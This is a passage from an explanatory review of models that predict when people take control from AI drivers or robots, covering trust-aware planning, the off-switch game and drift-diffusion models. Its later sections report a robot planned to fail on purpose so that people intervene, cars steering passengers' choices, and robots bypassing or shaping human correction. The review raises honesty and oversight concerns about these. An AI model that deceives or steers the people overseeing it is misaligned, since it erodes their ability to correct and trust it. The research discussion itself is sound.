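Even if observers expect Jane to follow the softmax rule, she may not. The participants had read how the two drivers behave, so some of their expectations may have come from the instructions. They also knew that every trip would fail, and a wrong judgment had no consequences for them. A driver has to choose before knowing the outcome and may care about comfort or about who will be blamed. Studies in which people make the choice themselves are therefore better evidence about θ, L and the shape of the rule.

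No direct follow-up seems to have appeared. Tsirtsis reports the same experiment and results in the 2025 thesis, and still lists fitting the fixed settings as future work. Stanford CICL's *Publications*, the list kept by Gerstenberg's lab, contains many later papers on responsibility and mental simulation, but none whose title mentions driving or switching control.

The researchers have published their simulation code, study interface and all their data, so anyone could recalculate E with other values of θ and τ and see whether the ranking of the models changes. Estimating how drivers choose would require new data, which the same interface could collect if each commute stopped at the AI's question and the participant answered in Jane's place.

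## Predicting takeovers from belief in the AI, and planning around them

Some researchers have fitted a softmax rule to people's decisions about whether to leave a machine in control. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) had people work with a robot arm to clear three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The robot reached for one object at a time, and the person either let it continue or stepped in and moved the object. In *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021) used almost the same model for a self-driving car. The driver decides whether to take over as the car approaches a pedestrian crossing the road, an obstacle in its lane or an oncoming truck in the next lane.

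In both models, the person believes that the AI will cope with probability b. The value of leaving it in control is

v = b · r_success + (1 − b) · r_failure

The two r terms are the rewards if the AI succeeds and if it fails. Stepping in is always worth zero. The softmax rule then becomes

P(leave the AI in control) = 1 / [1 + exp(−v)]

The belief depends on the person's trust in the AI, u, which runs from 1 to 7:

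b = 1 / [1 + exp(−(κu + λ))]

The researchers estimate κ and λ from people's choices, separately for each kind of object or incident. With invented values of 1 for κ and −3 for λ, a driver with a trust of 3 believes the car has a 50 percent chance of coping with a pedestrian. This belief rises to 73 percent at a trust of 4 and 88 percent at 5. With Sheng and colleagues' rewards for a pedestrian, 3 and −9, the chance of a takeover is 95 percent at a trust of 3, 56 percent at 4 and 17 percent at 5.

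Jane's estimates come from simulated trips, so Tsirtsis and colleagues can calculate them before she makes any choice. The researchers here instead infer beliefs from choices. Their rule also accounts for how bad a failure would be, which Jane's model leaves out because every failure means arriving late.

### Working through the rewards

The table shows Sheng and colleagues' rewards and the takeover rates that follow from them at four levels of belief.

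| Incident | Reward if the car succeeds | Reward if it fails | b = 0.5 | b = 0.75 | b = 0.9 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 3 | −9 | 95% | 50% | 14% | 5% |
| Obstacle | 2 | −6 | 88% | 50% | 23% | 12% |
| Oncoming truck | 1 | 0 | 38% | 32% | 29% | 27% |

For a pedestrian, v is 12b − 9, which is zero when b is 0.75. A driver who gives the car a lower chance of success than that will probably take over. For an obstacle, v is also zero when b is 0.75, but the stakes are smaller, so the driver's choice is closer to 50-50 on either side of that point.

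For the truck, v equals b, which lies between zero and one, so the predicted takeover rate stays between 27 and 50 percent whatever the driver believes. When Sheng and colleagues later tested 22 people in a driving simulator, none of them took over for the truck. If each had taken over with a probability of 27 percent, the lowest predicted rate, the chance of seeing no takeovers would have been about one in a thousand.

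The rule fails here because it has no choice sensitivity, θ, so the size of the rewards also determines how noisy the choice is. Multiplying every reward by eight would leave the even points where they are, but a driver with complete confidence in the car would take over for the truck only about once in 3,000 times. Without θ, the rule also oddly predicts that a driver who is certain the car will cope takes over more than five times as often for a harmless truck as for a pedestrian, because the reward for passing a truck safely is so small.

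Chen and colleagues told their participants the rewards before the task. Sheng and colleagues set theirs by ranking how hard each incident is to handle and how much damage a failure would do, but drivers may value the outcomes differently. Suppose a driver thinks the car has a 90 percent chance of coping with a pedestrian but dreads an accident enough to value it at −27. The value of leaving the car in control is then zero, and the driver takes over half the time. A researcher who assumes −9 would conclude that the driver puts the car's chance of coping at 75 percent.

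The model also leaves out the human's own chance of success. Sheng and colleagues gave manual driving a reward of zero because they wanted to favour letting the driver read or use a phone, but drivers can hit pedestrians too. If a driver expects to fail one time in five, and failure has a reward of −9 as it does for the AI, the expected reward for taking over is −1.8. The even point then falls from 0.75 to 0.6. The omission would be serious in Jane's case, because her knowledge of the closed road matters only because it makes her a better driver than the AI.

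### How much trust adds

Sheng and colleagues collected their data online from 100 people, who watched videos filmed from the driver's seat. Each video stopped as the car approached an incident, and the participant chose whether to take over. The next video showed either the car or a human driver handling the incident. Participants then answered four questions, including how far they could count on the car to do its job and how much they trusted it overall. The researchers averaged the answers into a trust score. Each participant did this nine times, three for each kind of incident.

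The researchers compared the rule above with a version in which b is fixed for each incident and does not depend on trust. Over 900 choices, the log-likelihood was −359 with trust and −447 without it, compared with −624 for a coin flip. Spread evenly over the choices, these figures correspond to a probability of 0.67 for each actual choice with trust, 0.61 without it and 0.5 for the coin. The version with trust has three more coefficients, but three useless coefficients would not produce a gain this large.

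Part of that gain may come from differences between people. The version without trust gives all 100 participants the same probability of taking over for a pedestrian. Cautious people may report lower trust and take over more often than relaxed people, and trust scores would then improve the predictions even if changes in trust had no effect on anyone's choices. Comparing the model with one that gives each participant a fixed tendency to take over would settle this.

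Chen and colleagues fitted the same two models to data from 222 people, and trust helped much less. The log-likelihood was −153.4 with trust and −156.4 without. Adding three useless coefficients would produce a gain of 3 or more about one time in nine, so this is weak evidence that trust improves the prediction. The totals are also hard to interpret. Each person made five choices, three of them about bottles, which have the same rewards as the truck. The rule therefore can't give more than a 73 percent probability to letting the robot take a bottle, so the bottle choices alone should bring the total to −209 or lower. The reported figures must cover only some of the choices or include something else.

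Both teams also modelled how trust changes after each incident. The new trust score comes from a bell curve centred on αu + β, where α and β depend on what happened. Chen and colleagues found that trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it dropped something, with a larger fall if trust had been high. When the person stepped in, trust stayed level or fell slightly. Sheng and colleagues found similar results for takeovers, but they never showed the car failing, because their ethics board did not allow videos of crashes or near-crashes.

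Low trust can therefore sustain itself. A driver who doesn't trust the car takes over, never sees that it would have handled the situation, and has no reason to trust it more next time.

### How a machine plans with the prediction

A machine that can predict takeovers can take them into account when it decides what to do. The usual framework is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, the single-planner version of the framework behind Jane's grid. Here the planner can't see the driver's trust. To choose a route, the planner does the following:

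1. Give a probability to each level of trust that the driver might have.
2. For each road the car could take next, look up the likely incident and calculate the chance of a takeover at each level of trust.
3. Use the trust model to work out how the driver's trust would change if they took over and if they didn't.
4. Repeat the calculation for the roads that follow, up to the destination, and add up the expected rewards.
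5. Take the road with the highest total.

A driver's actions can also reveal their trust. Suppose a driver's trust is equally likely to be 3 or 5. With the invented coefficients, the probability that the driver leaves the car in control near a pedestrian is 5 percent if their trust is 3 and 83 percent if it is 5. If the driver doesn't take over, Bayes' rule raises the probability that their trust is 5 from 50 to 95 percent.

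The order of incidents matters, as a small example shows. A driver starts with a trust of 4. The car always succeeds when left in control, and each success raises trust by one. The car meets one pedestrian and one truck. If the pedestrian comes first, the driver takes over for the pedestrian 56 percent of the time, and the expected reward for the whole trip is 2.0. If the truck comes first, the driver will probably watch the car pass it safely. The chance of a takeover for the pedestrian then drops to 30 percent, and the expected reward rises to 2.8.

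Sheng and colleagues' planner showed the same pattern on a map with eleven locations. When it used the takeover model that included trust, it chose a route with an oncoming truck first, then an empty road, an obstacle and finally a pedestrian. With the trust-free model, it chose a route on which the pedestrian came first and the truck last.

The trust-free route is a weak baseline by chance. If takeover rates never change, the order of the incidents doesn't affect the total reward. The two routes have the same four stretches in a different order, so the trust-free planner should have scored them equally and could have picked either. It picked the one with the hardest incident first, which is about the worst order for building trust.

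### Trying the plans on people

Eleven people drove each route in a simulator on a moving platform. An alarm sounded before every incident, and drivers who took over had to return control to the car afterwards. Drivers on the trust-based route earned higher total rewards (F(1, 20) = 9.14, p < 0.01). The group averages differed by about 1.3 standard deviations, which is large, though with so few drivers the true gap could be much smaller. Drivers on the trust-based route also rated the car as more reliable and the route as closer to how they would like to drive.

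Drivers' scores depended only on when they took over. The car handled every incident safely, so a driver who took over lost the reward for that incident. Nobody took over for the truck, so the groups could differ only at the pedestrian and the obstacle. The result means that people took over less at these two incidents when they met the truck first and the pedestrian last. Some of the difference might come from getting used to the simulator.

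Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 201 people online and 20 who worked with a real robot. One version of the robot took people's trust into account when planning and started with the bottles, leaving the glass until last. The other ignored trust and started with the glass, the most valuable object. Online, people stepped in 54 percent less often for the can and 31 percent less often for the glass when the robot planned with trust. With the real robot, nobody in the trust group stepped in for the can, and interventions for the glass were 71 percent lower. Total rewards were significantly higher with trust planning in both experiments, by about 0.4 standard deviations online and 1.5 with the real robot.

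Average trust over the whole task did not differ significantly between the two versions. This is only weak evidence against the plan, because the plan works by choosing when the robot reaches for the glass. People who saw the robot start with the glass had to decide at their initial level of trust, and any trust they gained later couldn't affect that choice.

### A driver who wants a doughnut

In these experiments, stepping in was always a mistake, because the machine never failed. A driver may also overrule an AI because their goals differ. In *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022) imagine someone who wants to eat healthily and asks a car to drive to the nearest vegan restaurant. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop. When the shop is close enough, the passenger takes control, stops for a doughnut and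 regrets it later.

The passenger's preferences depend on distance because of *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward t steps away by 1 + γt. Suppose a doughnut is worth 5, the vegan meal is worth 10, and γ is 1. When the doughnut is one step away and the meal is five, their discounted values are 2.5 and 1.7, so the passenger prefers the doughnut. Ten steps earlier, the values are 0.42 and 0.63, so the passenger prefers the meal.

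In this model, the AI proposes each move, and the passenger can allow it or override it. Overriding takes some effort, c. The passenger overrides whenever the best alternative is better than the AI's move by more than c, with no choice noise. They assume that the AI will do what they want from the next step on, so they judge only the current move.

The AI doesn't know c or γ and has to learn them from the passenger's overrides. In simulations with a strongly tempted passenger, the results depended on the cost of overriding:

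- With c at 0.2 or below, the passenger overrode the AI whenever they disagreed and ended up at the doughnut shop.
- With c between 0.21 and 0.4, the AI first tried the direct route and lost control. It then learned to take a detour two steps longer that kept away from the shop, and the passenger let it.
- With c above 0.4, the passenger stayed put even on the direct route.

Çelikok and colleagues also tested the reverse situation, in another grid where the human was right about the world and the AI was wrong. There, the AI learned to behave better from the human's overrides, so a planner should not treat every takeover as something to avoid. All the humans in these tests were simulated, and nobody has shown that real passengers would accept the detour.

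### When a machine should leave the choice to a person

A machine that predicts people will make mistakes has a reason to stop asking for their approval. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this using a robot that is designed to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow the plan or switch the robot off. The human allows a plan worth U with probability 1/[1 + exp(−θU)], the same rule Jane uses.

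Imagine a car considering a shortcut. It gives a 75 percent chance that the shortcut is worth 2 to the passenger and a 25 percent chance that it is worth −2. Taking it without asking has an expected value of 1. A passenger who always chose correctly would raise this to 1.5 by rejecting the bad shortcuts. If the passenger chooses correctly only with probability q, asking is worth

0.75 · 2q − 0.25 · 2(1 − q) = 2q − 0.5

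This is more than 1 only if q is above 0.75. The car should ask when the passenger is more likely to be right than its own best guess, which here requires a θ above about 0.55.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general version for a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

σ² · E[slope] − |μ| · P(correction)

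The slope is how quickly the chance of permission rises as the plan gets better, and a correction is a human decision against the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well the human's choices track the plan's value. The second is what the robot would lose if the human's corrections were random. Waiting for a perfectly rational human to decide is never a bad idea, but a robot that is sure of the right action will bypass anyone who might choose wrongly. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

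Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants would preserve its tendency to wait but make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, replace the logistic noise with bell-curve noise and have the robot learn what the human wants from earlier choices. They also conclude that a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences.

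When Jane refuses the AI's offer because she knows about the closed road, an AI without that information could easily mistake her refusal for noise. It would then estimate a θ that is too low and, given this result, become less willing to ask her, even though she was right to refuse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a human may know something crucial that the robot doesn't, which is a reason to keep an off switch even on a robot that knows exactly what the human wants.

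### Estimating the human during the task

Trust questionnaires are impractical in traffic, so a car would have to learn about its driver from what the driver does. Two papers from 2026 propose ways to do this.

Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, summarise the human in a single number, p, the probability that the human will actually take control when an override is called for. They do not model the belief or trust behind it. Let G be the saving from having the human in control instead of the AI. An attempt by the human to take over costs h and succeeds with probability p, so its expected gain is pG − h. If the AI also asks for the handover, control is certain to change, but this adds a cost of a, and the gain is G − h − a. An override is better than doing nothing if G is above h/p, and better than an agreed handover if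 G is below a/(1 − p). Both can be true only if

p ≥ h/(h + a)

Banik and Hovakimyan used 0.3 for h and 0.2 for a, which gives a threshold of 0.6. If p is 0.7, an override is the best choice when G is between 0.43 and 0.67. If p is 0.3, an override is never the best choice, and the AI should not count on the human to step in.

The method was tested on a simulated drone descending to a target height, with a simulated human whose p changed during the flight. The planner had an average cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the human always flew and 45.6 when the AI did. A simple rule that gave the human control whenever the drone was far from its target did worst, at 55.3, because it did not account for the cost of switching or the chance that the human would not respond. The planner was given p in advance. In practice, the machine would estimate p as the share of opportunities in which the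 human took over, or as a running average that gives recent behaviour more weight.

*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) estimates how many levels deep the human reasons about the robot. At the lowest level, the human acts as if the robot weren't there. The robot works out its best response to that, a more sophisticated human responds to the robot, and so on for a few levels. During the task, the robot compares the system's actual motion with the motion each level predicts. It then gives each level a probability proportional to exp(−kR), where R is that level's accumulated prediction error and k is a scale factor. If k is 5 and two levels have errors of 0.2 and 0.5, the level with the smaller error is about 4.5 times as likely.

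This softmax rule describes the robot's uncertainty about the human, while the one in Jane's model describes her choice. The human and the robot also steer at the same time, so nobody decides whether to switch. In simulations, the estimates moved towards the simulated human's true mix of levels, and the robot had lower costs than when it acted on the most likely level alone. The method can only assign levels that the designers computed beforehand, so it would assign one even to a driver who brakes for a reason that isn't in the model.

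### From predicting takeovers to steering them

A machine that can predict when people will step in can also influence whether they do. Chen and colleagues designed their robot to do this. In one calculation, the robot would fail to lift the glass nine times out of ten, so the human-robot team did better if the person stepped in. The researchers also allowed the robot to fail deliberately. The best plan was to start with the can and see whether the person intervened. If they didn't, the robot inferred that they trusted it too much, and it deliberately dropped the harmless bottles so that they would stop it from taking the glass.

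Chen and colleagues tested this plan only in simulation, where its reward averaged −1.36 over 10,000 runs, compared with −1.65 for a plan that tried to maximise trust. The difference is only about 0.06 standard deviations, but it supports their main reply to the worry about steering. They argue that a machine should aim for trust that matches its real abilities, and that their planner does this without being told to because it maximises the team's results. It raises trust when people are too cautious and lowers it when they are too relaxed.

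That reply depends on the car having an accurate estimate of its own abilities. Suppose a car's planner assumes that the car handles 99 percent of encounters with pedestrians safely, when it really handles 70 percent. Using Sheng and colleagues' rewards, the planner would calculate an expected reward of 2.88 each time the driver leaves the car in control, while the true figure is −0.6. It would then choose actions that prevent takeovers that would have made everyone safer. Their simulator study couldn't reveal this problem, because the car never failed and fewer takeovers were always better. A proper test would use a car that sometimes fails, and check whether drivers take over more often in the situations where it does.

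The dropped bottles also raise a problem of honesty, because the plan works only if the person takes the failures as genuine. Chen and colleagues assume that people will not expect the robot to deceive them. They explain that their robot arm cannot speak and so has no other way to tell the person about its limits. A car with a screen could instead warn the driver that it is bad at a certain kind of junction.

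Çelikok and colleagues reply that the AI must never remove an option from the human, so a passenger is always free to override every move. Overriding is also a burden because the passenger wants to leave the driving to the car. This rule protects the passenger from being locked in, but it doesn't stop the car from influencing their choices. The detour succeeds because it keeps the doughnut shop at a distance and because objecting to a slightly longer route is too much trouble. In the story, the passenger has asked for help with eating healthily, but a company could use the same method to take its passengers past a particular shop. The passenger sees only the next move, not the plan behind it.

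The aim designers choose therefore matters a lot. Sheng and colleagues also calculated routes for a car that maximises the driver's trust on arrival, since trust affects whether people will use such cars in future. That car does not take the shortest route. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest that designers can influence p with alerts, workload and "trust calibration". They recommend alerting people who take over too rarely, and see a possible opportunity to build trust in the AI when people take over more than the threshold requires. But p could also be high for someone like Jane, who often takes over because she knows the roads.

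The off-switch game gives a robot a reason not to disable the switch, but it doesn't address this kind of influence. The robot in the game can act, wait or switch itself off, and none of these moves changes what the human believes about the plan. A robot that could also choose what to show the human might keep the human from pressing the switch without disabling it.

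## Models that learn from experience or decide over time

On her first trip with a new AI, Jane can only imagine how well it will do. After fifty trips, she could instead go by how often each driver has got her to work on time. One family of models assumes that people do this, learning the value of each option from past results. Another family assumes that evidence builds up over time until a person has enough to decide whether to switch, so these models also predict when the person will decide.

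### Trust against self-confidence

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, model a person who supervises an automatic system and can switch it on or off at any time. The person keeps an estimate Q of how capable the system is, and a similar estimate of their own skill. While they can see how the system is doing, they correct Q by part of its error at each time step n:

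Q(n) = Q(n − 1) + [C(n − 1) − Q(n − 1)]/b₁

C is the system's true capability, and b₁ is larger when the display reveals less. When the person can't see the system's performance, Q drifts back towards its initial value, closing 1/b₀ of the gap at each step. Trust, here on a scale from about 0 to 1, follows the estimate with a delay:

u(n) = (1 − s) · u(n − 1) + s · Q(n) + ε

A larger s makes trust change faster, and ε is random noise. Self-confidence follows the person's estimate of their own skill in the same way. The person turns the automation on when trust minus self-confidence rises above a threshold, and takes over when it falls below the negative of that threshold. In between, they don't switch.

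Suppose Jane's trust is 1, her self-confidence stays at 0.7, and the AI's capability suddenly drops to 0.2. With b₁ at 2, s at 0.5, a threshold of 0.27 and no noise, her trust falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.45 and then 0.35, and she takes over at the fourth step. If the AI then recovers fully and she can see this while she drives, she gives control back after seven steps. If she can see its performance only when it is driving, Q moves slowly back towards its initial value of 1, and with b₀ at 50 she takes about 160 steps to give control back. Gao and Lee suggest that this difference explains why trust recovered quickly after failures in some experiments and not in others.

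Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange juice plant by hand or automatically. Faults in one mode or the other grew worse over a series of four-minute trials. The model accounted for 74 to 79 percent of the variance in how much people used the automation. Gao and Lee chose the settings partly by searching for a good fit to these same data, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the model would predict a new task. They also give the noise a variance of 0.1, but their formula gives the threshold of 0.27 only if 0.1 is the standard deviation.

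The threshold affects the fit most. People usually spent a whole trial in one mode. In one of the four conditions, removing the threshold made the simulated operators switch back and forth, and the fit fell from 79 to 6 percent. Raising the threshold to 0.7 made the first choice permanent and lowered the fit to 4 percent. A softmax rule reapplied every few seconds would cause the same switching as removing the threshold. Tsirtsis and colleagues avoid this problem because Jane decides only once.

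The model has no softmax rule, but its simulated choices come close to following one. When Gao and Lee plotted the simulated use of automation against trust minus self-confidence, a logistic curve with a slope parameter of 5.13 fitted well (R² = 0.97). The curve gives an 85 percent chance of using the automation when trust exceeds self-confidence by 0.25, compared with 88 percent under Jane's rule. Earlier experiments found curves of this shape in people. Because a model without a softmax rule can also produce an S-shaped curve, finding one in real switching decisions would not show that people apply a softmax rule to simulated chances.

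### Learning the value of each mode

Gao and Lee's model receives the true capabilities as inputs, and its operators never do the task. *Cognitive Modeling of Automation Adaptation in a Time Critical Task* (Morita, Miwa and colleagues, 2020) simulates a person who has to steer and learn at the same time. The simulation uses ACT-R, a general computer model of human thinking with separate parts for seeing, moving and choosing. Each step takes a realistic time, such as 50 milliseconds to apply one if-then rule.

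Every rule, such as "press the left key" or "switch to automatic", has a utility U. When several rules fit the situation, the model chooses among them by softmax, with probabilities proportional to exp(U/t), so 1/t takes the place of θ. The value of t is proportional to a noise setting. After a reward R, the model updates the utility of each rule it has used since the last reward:

Uᵢ(n) = Uᵢ(n − 1) + α · [Rᵢ(n) − Uᵢ(n − 1)]

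With the learning rate α at 0.2, a utility of 5 rises to 6 after a reward of 10 and falls to 4 after a reward of zero. After three more updates, a reward has about half its original weight. Neither the choice nor the update involves looking ahead.

The task came from an earlier experiment with 63 people. A winding line scrolled down the screen, and participants had to keep a red circle on it. They could steer with the arrow keys or let an automatic mode steer, and switch at any time with the space bar. Only some steering commands reached the circle. The share that did had five possible levels, from 30 to 70 percent, set separately for each mode, which gave 25 combinations. Participants had 40 seconds with each combination, so they had little time to find out which mode was better.

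People used the automatic mode more when it was more reliable and when their own steering was less reliable. They switched most often when both modes were poor. The standard version of ACT-R reproduced these patterns badly, so Morita and colleagues made two changes. First, they added up rewards over the time since the last one, because key presses take time and the manual rules therefore collected rewards less often. Second, they added a gate that allows a switch only if the other mode's utility is at least as high as the current one's. The ungated model could abandon a mode without comparing it directly with the alternative. Following Gao and Lee, they treat the utility of the automatic mode as trust and that of the manual mode as self-confidence.

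| Version of the model | R², time in automatic mode | R², number of switches | Typical error in switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.462 | 0.433 | 14.8 |
| Rewards added up over time | 0.794 | 0.683 | 15.6 |
| Gate | 0.618 | 0.612 | 11.1 |
| Both changes | 0.945 | 0.798 | 6.0 |

The best version predicted time in automatic mode very well but still switched too often, with a typical error of six switches in 40 seconds. The gate may be part of the reason, because it opens as soon as one utility overtakes the other, whereas Gao and Lee's operators wait for a clear difference. Morita and colleagues suggest a different remedy, adding emotional reactions such as disappointment.

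The results are not evidence for the softmax part of the model, because Morita and colleagues report a noise setting of zero, ACT-R's default. With that setting, the softmax formula would divide by zero. If the noise only approaches zero, the model always chooses the rule with the highest utility. Differences between runs would then come from the random lines, lost commands and ties between rules.

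The results don't count against simulation either. Participants could not know how reliable each mode was until they had tried it, so they all had to learn from experience. Someone who learned the two failure rates and then imagined the next few seconds under each mode would also use the automatic mode more as its reliability rose.

### Trying the AI to find out

Someone who learns only from results has a reason to try an option that looks worse, because trying it provides information. *Metacognitive Bandits*, by Kumar, Patel and colleagues, models this as a *bandit problem*, in which a person repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. Here the options are relying on oneself and asking an AI. People see how well they do on their own, but learn about the AI only when they ask it.

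The model compares upper confidence bounds, which are high but still plausible values for how often each option is right, and applies a softmax rule to the difference. Kumar and colleagues used the 90th percentile and subtracted 0.1 from the AI's bound to account for the effort of asking. Suppose a person initially considers every success rate equally likely. An AI they have never tried gets a bound of 0.9. If it is right once in two attempts, the bound is 0.80, and if it is right ten times in twenty, the bound is 0.63. The person is therefore less willing to try the AI after twenty attempts than after two, although it was right half the time in both cases.

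Over 240 trials, participants in the accompanying experiment judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. They were right 69 percent of the time on their own, and the AI was right 81 percent of the time. Some people still stopped asking the AI for advice after a few trials, while others asked throughout. The simulated participants varied in a similar way, because those who see the AI make an early mistake may stop asking and never see it do better. People also asked more when they were less confident, as the model predicts. Kumar and colleagues compared only these general patterns and did not fit the model to individuals. Asking for advice is also less of a commitment than handing over control, because the person can ignore the answer.

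Jane's rule has no such bonus for information. This makes sense for a single commute, because she has no later decision in which to use what she learns. Leaving out the bonus would be a real shortcoming for modeling a driver who faces the same choice every morning.

### Evidence that builds up to a boundary

The *drift-diffusion model*, which psychologists have used widely for quick decisions, predicts how long a person takes to make a single choice, which none of these models do. Let x be the evidence that the AI is the better choice. x starts at zero and moves up or down at an average speed g, the *drift rate*, with random noise of variance σ² per second. Jane lets the AI drive if x reaches the *boundary* at a before the one at −a, and drives herself if it reaches −a first. Her total response time is the time x takes to reach a boundary plus the *non-decision time* she needs to take in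 the situation and move her hands.

Let p(x) be the probability of reaching the upper boundary first, starting from x. This probability must equal its own average an instant later, which leads to

g · p′(x) + (σ²/2) · p″(x) = 0

with p(−a) = 0 and p(a) = 1. Solving this equation for a start at zero gives

p(0) = 1/[1 + exp(−2ag/σ²)]

If the drift rate is proportional to the AI's lead, so that g = mΔ, the choice probability follows the softmax rule exactly, with θ = 2am/σ². This result requires a constant drift rate, fixed boundaries and a starting point midway between them. The average time to reach a boundary is (a/g) · tanh(ag/σ²).

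With invented values of 1 for a and σ and 4 for m, θ is 8 and the times are as follows.

| AI's lead | Chooses the AI | Average decision time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.48 |

Decision times can distinguish between causes that produce the same choices. Doubling a makes Jane more cautious, and doubling m makes her better at reading the evidence. Either change raises θ to 16, so she chooses the AI 98 percent of the time at a lead of 0.25. But she takes 1.93 seconds on average if a is doubled and 0.48 seconds if m is doubled.

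Evidence could also come from simulation. Suppose Jane imagines pairs of trips, one with each driver, until one driver is two successes ahead. In the two-route example with both roads open, she would choose the AI 90 percent of the time, after an average of 6.4 pairs. With exactly ten pairs and no choice noise, she would choose it 88 percent of the time, so stopping early saves effort without reducing accuracy.

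In this version, the odds of choosing the AI depend on the ratio between the two drivers' odds of success, whereas in softmax they depend on the difference between their chances. If the AI's chance is 0.54 and Jane's is 0.46, she chooses the AI 66 percent of the time, about the same as under softmax with θ at 8. If the chances are 0.98 and 0.90, the difference is still 0.08, so softmax's prediction stays the same, but in this version she chooses the AI 97 percent of the time.

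### What affects the timing of a takeover

Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling takeover decisions in driving automation*, fitted a drift-diffusion model to takeovers by 64 drivers in a simulator. In each of eight drives, the car sounded a tone 150 metres before roadworks and would hit the barrier unless the driver intervened. It travelled at either 40 or 100 km/h, which left about 13.5 or 5.4 seconds respectively. The researchers also varied the daylight and the spacing of the streetlights, since closely spaced lights make the road seem to pass faster. Half the drivers were experienced. Before driving, all the drivers read how many human interventions the car had needed in 1,000 km of testing. The figure was two for half of them and nine for the rest, though the car behaved identically for both groups.

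Every driver had to take over, so the model has a single boundary and predicts when people act, not what they choose. The boundary also falls with time, to represent growing urgency, and is at about half its starting height after three seconds. The fitted model assigns the effects as follows:

- Evidence builds up faster at the higher speed and with closely spaced streetlights, and slightly more slowly in daylight.
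- Experienced drivers have a boundary about 7 percent higher, so they wait for more evidence before acting.
- Drivers who expect a reliable car have 0.34 seconds more non-decision time, which the researchers attribute to less attentive monitoring.

The researchers decided in advance which factor could affect which part of the model. They used the data to estimate the size of each effect, but could not establish from it, for example, that experience changes caution and not the speed of reading the road. They tested a version in which every factor affected only the drift rate, but not one that swapped the roles of experience and reliability. The drift-only version's predicted takeover times were off by 0.216 seconds on average, compared with 0.076 for the chosen version.

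The small error is puzzling because the model gives the same prediction to all drivers with the same experience and briefing in the same conditions. Such drivers must therefore have differed by less than a tenth of a second on typical trials. The researchers also calculated the errors on the trials they had used to fit the model, so new drivers would be a better test.

#### When no alarm sounds

An accumulating signal could also explain when a driver starts to consider a takeover, which the simulation model does not specify. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) had people watch a simulated car steer round a bend. In each trial, the steering developed an error without warning, and the car drifted towards the edge of the road at a speed that depended on the size of the error. When the drift was slow, people took longer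 to respond and their response times varied more. Their responses also depended on whether they were doing a memory task at the same time.

A person who builds up evidence of error until it reaches a boundary would behave like this, because a weak signal takes longer to reach the boundary and noise has more time to affect the result. Mole and colleagues describe earlier models that explain in the same way why drivers brake late when adaptive cruise control fails. One version assumes people build up evidence more slowly while the car is in control. Another assumes they ignore whatever they expect the car to deal with. The second version requires them to predict what the car will do, so it includes some of the imagining in Jane's model.

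#### Active inference

Models based on *active inference* combine prediction and evidence. Like Jane, the person updates a belief about the world with each observation. They then choose the action they expect to bring about what they want to observe and to reduce their uncertainty. Glancing in the mirror can be the best action because it reduces uncertainty, even though it doesn't move the car.

*Active Inference Models of AV Takeovers* reports that such a model accurately captured takeover times in a driving simulator. The fitted settings correlated with what drivers said about themselves. Tired drivers were less certain whether they needed to take over, because they were worse at working out the state of the road from what they saw. Drivers with better awareness of the situation had a more precise idea of the road and how it might change. These correlations don't show that changing a driver's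 tiredness would change the settings. Schumann, Engström and colleagues, in *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior*, apply the same theory to human drivers avoiding a crash when there is no handover.

Active inference is closer to Jane's simulations than to learning from rewards, because the person looks ahead before acting. Unlike the simulations, it gives information a value of its own, as the bandit model does.

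#### The seconds after a handover

Some driver models cover only what happens once the person has control. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulate a driver with three limits: errors in judging distance, a strong reaction to objects that approach fast, and a delay between deciding and moving. The model compares the car's path over the last half second with the paths that different settings would produce. It keeps the settings that match best, updates them as the driver continues, and uses them to predict the next three seconds.

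The researchers recorded 1,312 takeovers by 41 people in a simulator. The model gave at least half a second's warning in 89.5 percent of 200 takeovers that ended in a collision. A similar model without the human limits did so in 41.5 percent, and one that assumed constant speeds did so in 22.0 percent. But the test includes no safe takeovers, so a model that warned all the time would score 100 percent.

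This model predicts how well a person drives after a handover, not whether they choose one. Using it as the simulated driver could still improve forecasts of that choice, because the simulated Jane currently drives as well in her first second at the wheel as at any other time. In the recordings by Sun and colleagues, more than a quarter of takeovers ended in a collision.

### Telling simulation from learning

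A road layout that nobody has driven before is the clearest test of whether a person chooses by learned values or by simulation. Suppose Jane has let the AI drive ten times, and it has always arrived on time. If she started with a value of 0.5 for the AI and learns at a rate of 0.2, that value is now 0.95. Her value for driving herself, based on her own record, is 0.5. One morning, she hears that route B is closed and that the AI doesn't know. Her learned values haven't changed, so if she chooses by them and θ is 8, the probability that she lets the AI drive is 97 percent. If she simulates both drivers, as in the two-route example, the probability is 27 percent.

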